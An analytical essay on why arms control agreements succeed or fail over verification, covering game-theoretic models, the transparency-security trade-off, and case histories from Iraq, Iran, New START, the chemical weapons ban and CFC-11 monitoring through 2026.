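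Iklé therefore wanted responses that left the cheater worse off than before it cheated. If punishment reduced the cheater's payoff from 1 to −5, the required probability would fall from 50% to 20% when T is 5, but only from 95% to 83% when T is 41. The country that imposes the punishment must also spend more on defence and risk a sharper military competition.

By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, and Roberts saw problems that Iklé had not foreseen. American allies often disbelieved American evidence. The Reagan administration, for example, failed to persuade many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Another problem is that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only the cheater's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North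 Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. More countries should be willing to respond to a breakout that threatened everyone, but they would have less time to argue about the evidence.

Some critics think the United States should expect to lose out in such agreements. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) surveys a century in which, on this view, Americans repeatedly relied on other parties to keep their word and ended up at a disadvantage. This is an objection to trusting promises, but it doesn't explain why two governments that distrust each other, and would both gain from a limit, don't simply agree to thorough inspections.

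### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer that question with a model of two states in a dispute. State B can arm itself, and state A wants to know whether it is doing so. An extension in which both can arm gives similar results. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action against it. The action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
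2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once and has to offer B more from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, B can try again in the next round. A may still find out about the failed attempt, and is more likely to if B is open.

If B opens itself to inspection, A gains more than evidence of compliance. Inspectors at a military base may learn how to attack it, and spies among them may recruit informants or help to organise a coup. B's openness would therefore help A in a war or an arms race.

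Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. Both outcomes are wasteful. In a deal, B stops arming and A rewards it with a larger share. They can do this without inspections only if what B would lose if caught cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is at least as much as B can expect to gain from trying to arm, after subtracting the cost of the attempt.

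A's own spies and satellites have to be good enough to meet that condition. This is harder when B can arm quickly, or when the new weapons would matter a great deal or look like civilian goods. Schelling's warning about cheating in a world with few arms also applies here, so a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban.

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can let inspectors in. B must reveal enough to give A a good chance of catching it cheating, but not so much that A would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild B than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off.

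Suppose A needs at least a 60% chance of catching B, and B can safely allow enough access for at most an 80% chance. Any level of access that gives a chance between 60% and 80% will work, but if A needs 95%, no level will. A more decisive weapon raises the minimum A needs. In the model, it also lowers the maximum both sides can accept, because B has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

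In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, even for a weapon that B could build quickly and A could counter only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would be no less prepared than without a deal, and both sides would save money. But the model assumes that a single round of effort seldom succeeds, so A usually gets some warning. The result is less reassuring for a technology that might be developed in one round.

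A state's refusal to admit inspectors is also only weak evidence that it is hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out in their proofs that without a deal, both sides know state B will arm. B still keeps inspectors out, because opening up would weaken it in a conflict.

All this assumes that both rivals would gain from a deal and know it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that today's great powers meet this condition. Their leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as very dangerous, and each power fears that if it seems eager to negotiate, the others will demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

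### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations, beginning with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed UN inspectors for years.

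One explanation, which draws on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, is that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections to protect himself. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

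American intelligence could not settle the matter from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and kept most of its biological programme secret until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors, but it is harder to show that Washington would have left him in power once it was satisfied about his weapons.

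The second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties of Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and nobody could mistake it for anything else. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one from some source. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but that would not have changed the balance at sea. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, later asked what scale of evasion would matter militarily, given that total certainty is unobtainable.

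Armies and air forces were harder to monitor from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, and even the French admitted that Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. The Admiralty feared they would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Part of the worry was that inspections might show the French that Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany was worth little. The United States did not want Japan to learn about American defences in the Philippines.

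American and Soviet officials faced the same trade-off during the Cold War. A CIA report of 1951 noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but would expose more American secrets. Most of the agreements that followed covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on missile limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better spy satellites.

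The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of global arming over the past two centuries, measured by military spending. Not all of that spending can be attributed to the trade-off, because some of it would have gone on weapons that no agreement would have covered. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of the failures.

### Weapons that look like ordinary goods

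Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, which is why civilian aircraft complicated the talks between the wars. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask when such overlap prevents agreement. They examine 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. They judge each case on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors need a closer look when the uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is widely used, a closer look also reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

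| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: states agreed limits and relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: talks failed or produced no limits |

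Nuclear technology shows how the two properties can offset each other. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors can check what it is doing. But an inspector inside an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's civilian nuclear plants. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that the country was not building a bomb.

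Spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily. By the late 1970s both superpowers were operating craft that could approach a satellite and dock with it, an ability that could be used to repair the satellite or to wreck it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft might disclose too much about American capabilities. Two further rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

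Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The evidence is suggestive, but it rests on Vaynman and Volpe's own judgements about each technology, and the groups at both extremes are small. Of the 29 cases, only five fall in the dead zone and two in the most favourable group.

Vaynman and Volpe explain the missile limits of the 1970s differently from Coe and Vaynman, even though Jane Vaynman co-wrote both articles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and for missiles. Later it put its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change mattered separately from any improvement in satellites. If they are right, better sensors will not always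 be enough to make an agreement work, because the weapon itself may also need to become easier to recognise.

"Dual Use Deception" (2023) predicted that AI would fall in the "dead zone" for arms control, because the difference between military and civilian systems would lie deep in their code and AI would spread through both the armed forces and the economy. The paper suggested that states limit what they do with such technologies instead of what they possess, since an attack is easier to observe than a capability. It acknowledged that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be too late for a technology that gives a decisive advantage.

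### When better sensors make agreement harder

Better sensors help most when they work from outside a country's borders. A satellite can photograph the same bases with or without a treaty, so using its pictures to check compliance exposes nothing new. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article that builds on Coe and Vaynman's model, predicts that small, cheap satellites will make agreements more likely for this reason. Commercial satellites also make it easier to convince allies, because a government can publish commercial pictures without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

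Better sensors can make monitoring harder to agree on when they need the host's permission. Suppose inspectors want to replace their notebooks with a scanner that raises the chance of spotting a banned missile from 70% to 95%, but also records the design of the permitted missiles next to it. A host that tolerated the notebooks may refuse the scanner.

The inspecting side could promise to collect only what the treaty allows, but would have trouble proving it had kept that promise. A surveillance drone could leave its agreed route or take sharper pictures than it should. To show that the drone had done neither, the inspecting side might have to explain how its cameras and navigation work, which it wants to keep secret. An old instrument with well-known limits can therefore be easier to agree on than a better new one.

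AI raises a similar problem even if inspectors never use it on site. A host used to have a fair idea of which details to hide, but if its rival can use AI to combine scraps of information from many sources, the host can no longer tell which harmless-looking detail will reveal a secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* concludes that AI will probably make agreements less likely overall, although it also makes satellite pictures quicker to analyse. AI can also help cheats produce false images or design decoys that fool a rival's software, and a monitoring state that fears this will ask for more access.

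### Revealing less

Negotiators have found several ways to reduce the trade-off. Under managed access, the parties agree in advance where inspectors may go, when, and what they may see. During talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor, to be placed at the exit of a missile factory, that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides accepted more limited inspections of this kind in the 1987 treaty.

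American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise, providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this, arguing that Iran might have refused a deal with complete access because such access could have helped the United States choose targets. Managed access makes agreement easier but lowers the chance of detection. It works well when a 50% chance is enough, but a limit that needs 95% leaves much less room to restrict inspectors.

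Another approach is to use neutral inspectors, who see everything but report only whether the state is complying. This would remove the trade-off completely if each side believed that the inspectors would report the other's violations and that the other's spies had not infiltrated them. The CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq gave later governments a reason to doubt that inspection teams are free of spies.

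Engineers have also tried to build instruments that prove one fact and reveal nothing else. An information barrier takes a detailed measurement of a nuclear warhead or other object but shows the inspector only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Both sides must then trust the electronics that convert the measurement into the result.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that difficulty by never recording the secret. In a method that physicists published in 2014, the host loads two sets of neutron detectors with the negative of a warhead's image, without showing it to the inspector. The inspector then randomly chooses which set goes behind a warhead already accepted as genuine and which goes behind the object being tested. Neutrons passing through a matching object fill in the negative exactly, so every detector shows the same count and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's design. If the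 object doesn't match, or the host loaded the two sets differently, the counts will probably be uneven.

Such a test shows that two objects match, but it cannot rule out a third object in an undeclared building. A cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at secret sites, it will build a secret site, and its chance of being caught will be 30%. To raise that figure, inspectors must search places where the host says there is nothing to find, which may include its military bases or, as in Iraq, its ruler's home.

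## How have inspected limits fared?

Governments have sent inspectors to enforce limits on nuclear material, missiles and chemical weapons, and scientists check a ban on ozone-destroying gases by sampling the air. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, American-Russian missile limits and nuclear test bans. For each type of agreement, the strongest monitoring system had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed several secret facilities. This record excludes undiscovered violations and covers little of what happened after detection. Several limits broke down while everyone could see what was happening.

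### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by tracking uranium and plutonium, because getting suitable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Each government declares how much material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors take their own measurements, compare them with each plant's records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

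The agency defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a country needs for a first bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or as highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of that much within a month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is still inside spent reactor fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. Even meeting these targets would not guarantee a warning, because the agency estimates that a well-prepared country could turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bomb components in one to three weeks.

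Large plants are especially hard to check. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can't rely on the accounts alone, so they depend heavily on cameras, seals and being there in person. The whole inspection system covers more than 180 countries and costs the IAEA roughly €150 million a year, which is very little compared with military spending.

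The International Atomic Energy Agency's original inspection rules concentrated on declared sites, which is how Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before 1991. Since 1997 the agency has asked governments to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. According to Baker, inspectors working under the older rules repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but in every case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb.

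North Korea did not give up its nuclear program when inspectors found evidence that it was cheating. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let in its first inspectors in 1992. Within months, their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor about 8,000 spent fuel rods.

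That agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, extracted the plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than three years' warning before the test and spent most of that time negotiating, partly because a war would have put Seoul under artillery fire. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. The UN imposed sanctions after the test, but the expert panel that tracked violations ended in 2024, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

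### Iran's breakout time

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran chose its limits to leave enough time to respond to a violation. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also agreed to keep only about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

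The IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied when the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits openly. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and soon began enriching uranium to 60%, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. By 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

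In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports the agency's estimate that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attack. That stock contains 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. By November 2026 it had been unable to account for any of this stock for about a year and a half. Four Western governments complained about this at a board meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

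IAEA inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started first. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

A second war began in February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Western governments answer that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning.

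Iran's refusal to say where its uranium is does not prove that it is building a bomb, any more than Iraq's obstruction of inspectors did. Iran could be refusing because a truthful answer would help anyone planning to attack the country again. The strikes wrecked the plants that inspectors knew about, but nobody outside Iran can now calculate how quickly it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, because that depends on how many centrifuges survived and where the uranium went.

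### Counting warheads

The first American-Soviet missile agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance. On-site inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the inspections ended on schedule in 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. They publicly accused Russia in 2014, Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

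New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the longest-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each country could deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have at most 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use, so that neither could keep a large reserve for a quick breakout. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and put a unique identifier on each missile, so inspectors could recognise one that was not on the list. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the factory, which helped American satellites follow them.

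Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten of these could be at operational bases, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. These visits disrupted work at the base and brought foreign officers close to some of the country's most secret weapons.

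Inspecting only ten missiles a year is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If a country had put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, and inspectors chose ten at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it had overloaded 20%, the chance would be about 89%. A small violation could well go unnoticed for a year, but it would hardly change the balance between two arsenals of this size.

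The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, after the United States and Russia had carried out 328 of them. Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. It also stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia soon said it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States then withheld its own data.

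Even so, Russia seems to have kept roughly to the limits for the next three years. The US State Department found no large-scale activity above them, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this judgement relied on satellites and other remote intelligence, so monitoring continued even without inspectors. Russia may also have stayed near the limits because it was fighting an expensive war and because both countries had designed their modernisation programmes around them.

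In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did too. He proposed no verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not take up the offer. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that the administration wanted talks that also included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972.

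Both countries have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400; a full increase would take years | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800; hundreds within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

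Using all of this capacity would nearly double both arsenals, though the Federation thinks this is very unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to load more warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

Neither side appears to have started that race in the first months after the treaty expired. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington for the treaty's end, Mamrov (2026) reported in *Gatilov* for the Russian state news site Vesti. But he acknowledged that the United States was not yet talking about increasing its warheads, only about being ready to load spare ones and refit some aircraft. In August Pentagon officials previewed a new strategy that gives more weight to short-range nuclear weapons. It may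 also put less weight on the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, which would weaken the case for a larger long-range arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

The two sides may be showing restraint simply because they would gain little from adding warheads. Each already has well over a thousand ready for use, so a few hundred more would not let it disarm the other, and T is close to C. But the restraint is less than a year old, and neither country can now send inspectors to check it.

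On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has less reason to want limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes.

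### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watches governments destroy their declared stocks and visits chemical plants that could make new weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, after spending roughly $40 billion on its own share. The OPCW costs its members about €80 million a year, so destroying the weapons was far more expensive than monitoring.

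Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. A government that did so would risk exposing its intelligence sources and, if the inspectors found nothing, embarrassing itself.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. Government forces later used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

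The convention's members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this made Bashar al-Assad's government reveal what it had kept. After it fell in December 2024, its successors invited the inspectors back, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100 sites to check, about four times as many as Assad's government had declared.

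The other known breach involved a tiny quantity. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. Less than six months later somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling the discarded poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. In 2020 the OPCW found another agent of the same type in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

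The OPCW's statement about the declared stock may well have been accurate. An assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, and inspectors cannot realistically find an amount that small in a country the size of Russia. Western governments responded to the Salisbury attack by expelling about 150 Russian diplomats. In 2019 the convention's members added Novichoks to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls, and in 2023 they did not re-elect Russia to the OPCW's executive council.

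### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of gases that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most uses by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Governments report their own production, and no international inspectors visit the factories. But scientists measure the gases at stations around the world.

One of these gases, CFC-11, has no natural source and stays in the air for about 50 years. Scientists can therefore work out how much people are releasing. If B is the amount in the atmosphere and τ is how long the gas lasts on average, yearly emissions are

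E = ΔB + B/τ,

where ΔB is the change in B over the year, which is negative while the amount is falling. In round numbers, the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and loses about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, people must have released 55,000. Most of that comes from old foam and refrigerators. If the total falls by 30,000 tonnes, releases have risen to 70,000, and somebody may be making the gas again.

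In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012. The next year Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used weather models to trace polluted air that had reached stations in South Korea and Japan. They found that eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Much of it came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese foam manufacturers had meanwhile admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

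The Chinese government said it had found only a few small illegal producers, but it inspected foam factories and tightened its controls. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and returned to roughly their earlier level. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase, because few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

Scientists took more than five years to notice the illegal production and trace it to China. That was soon enough, because the ozone layer takes decades to recover and the extra gas probably delayed its recovery by about a year at most.

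Governments have good reasons to keep the Montreal Protocol even if nobody is watching. Members may not trade the restricted gases with countries that stay outside, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Chemical companies could make money from substitutes, and a fund paid for by rich countries has given developing ones more than $4 billion to help them switch. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that, because of the trade rules, once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

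China's government gained little from illegal CFC-11, but foam makers could save money by using it. A limit can therefore be close to self-enforcing between governments and still need policing within each country.

### Secret cheating and open exits

| Limit | What went wrong | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation Treaty, North Korea | Secret plutonium, then announced withdrawal | Inspectors' samples, within months |
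| 2015 deal with Iran | American withdrawal, then open Iranian breaches | Both sides announced what they were doing |
| INF Treaty | Russian tests of a banned missile, according to the United States, then American withdrawal | American intelligence |
| New START | Russian suspension, then expiry | Russia announced the suspension |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Hidden Syrian stocks, chemical attacks, Novichok poisonings | Victims and samples |
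| Montreal Protocol | Illegal production by companies | Air samples, after about five years |

Secret cheating damaged several of these limits, but the ones that ended did so publicly. The United States left two of them, one after accusing Russia of cheating and the other while Iran was complying. Monitoring makes it hard to break a limit secretly, but it cannot stop a government from leaving, and how much it helps depends on how other governments use the warning. They had years of warning about North Korea and Iran and still could not agree on a response that restored the limits.

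No regime has reached a point where all monitoring could safely stop. The INF Treaty came closest, since its inspections ended once the missiles were gone, but the United States kept watching by other means and says it caught Russia with a new missile a few years later. Inspectors might not have found that missile anyway, because they were allowed to visit only certain sites. CFC-11 emissions began to rise only a few years after the worldwide ban on production, and nobody would have known about the rise if governments had closed the measuring stations because of the ban.

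The amount of monitoring can still go down, although Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The negotiators of New START deliberately made its checks simpler and cheaper than those of its 1991 predecessor, START I. For example, they dropped most of the sharing of missile-test data because the new treaty did not restrict new types of missile.

### Must arms control fail?

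David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks that conflicting national aims are a more basic problem for arms control than monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that the United States seeks stability to preserve the existing world order, whereas China and Russia are arming themselves to overturn it. In his view, countries can easily agree on limits when they share the same aims and so don't need them, but the differences that make limits necessary also prevent a worthwhile agreement. He favours talking to rivals but warns against expecting negotiations to produce anything useful.

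One of Trachtenberg's main examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would see less need for a large offensive force if both countries remained open to attack. But the Soviet Union's biggest build-up of weapons able to destroy American forces came after the treaty. This is good evidence that the officials misjudged Soviet aims, but the build-up was in offensive weapons, which the treaty did not limit. The limits on defences lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

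The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and it also violated SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons. Egel and Vaynman, writing four years before Trachtenberg, think people often misread the effects of such violations. Neither agreement collapsed because of the Soviet breaches. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START I while the disputes over the breaches were still open, and settled those disputes only in 1989. Other countries did not rush to use chemical weapons after Syria did, or to build nuclear weapons after North Korea left the Nonproliferation Treaty.

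A treaty can be worth keeping even if a member cheats. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had doubts about Russian compliance from at least 2010, yet in 2014 the flights gave it information about Russian activities in Ukraine that it could share with allies without revealing its intelligence sources.

These cases show that one violation need not lead to others, but they do not show that the treaties were the reason. Most governments had no use for sarin, and American protection gave South Korea and Japan a reason not to build their own bombs. None of the violations gave the cheater a decisive advantage, so other governments could safely respond slowly or not at all.

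Events since 2021 support part of Trachtenberg's case. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that governments can still keep arms control separate from other disputes, as Washington and Moscow often did during the Cold War. But Russia also stayed close to the New START limits and offered to keep them for another year. Trachtenberg could reply that Russia was only trying to restrain the United States. Even so, a government willing to limit itself to restrain a rival has a reason to make an agreement.

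A country that hopes to overturn the existing order may also prefer a limit to an expensive race that it might lose, although China may want to catch up first. Trump said in November 2026 that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asks in return whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. If this account is accurate, China has set a condition rather than refused any limit, though the two countries are still far from an agreement.

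## Does the watching end once a weapon is given up?

Even if governments destroyed every nuclear weapon, the people who built them would still know how, and any country with a nuclear industry would still have much of the equipment. Inspectors would then have to switch from counting warheads to finding out how quickly each country could rebuild and whether any had started.

### Standing ready to rebuild

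Late in his life, Thomas Schelling came to think that abolishing nuclear weapons might be more dangerous than keeping a few. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that supporters of abolition had not worked out what would happen afterward. He thought "having the bomb" was a question of how many weapons a country could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to make its first two, while India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

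Schelling doubted that inspectors could find every hidden stock of bomb material. Enough plutonium for one weapon would fit in his freezer, or could lie at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide its radiation. He argued that a responsible government would therefore keep some for an emergency, and would have to assume that others had done the same.

Schelling's main worry about abolishing nuclear weapons was war. No country had them in 1939, but the United States invented and used them before the fighting ended. He thought that if another major war seemed near, every former nuclear power would rush to rebuild. The first to finish might bomb its rivals' laboratories and stockpiles, or threaten to do so unless they let its teams in to dismantle everything. In the meantime, intelligence agencies would give top priority to finding out where rivals planned to rebuild and how ready they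 were. Schelling therefore expected abolition to produce "a nervous world" with more watching than before.

The one hopeful possibility he saw was that, in a crisis, the rivals might agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the inspections already in place to check disarmament. That would work only if the inspections had never stopped.

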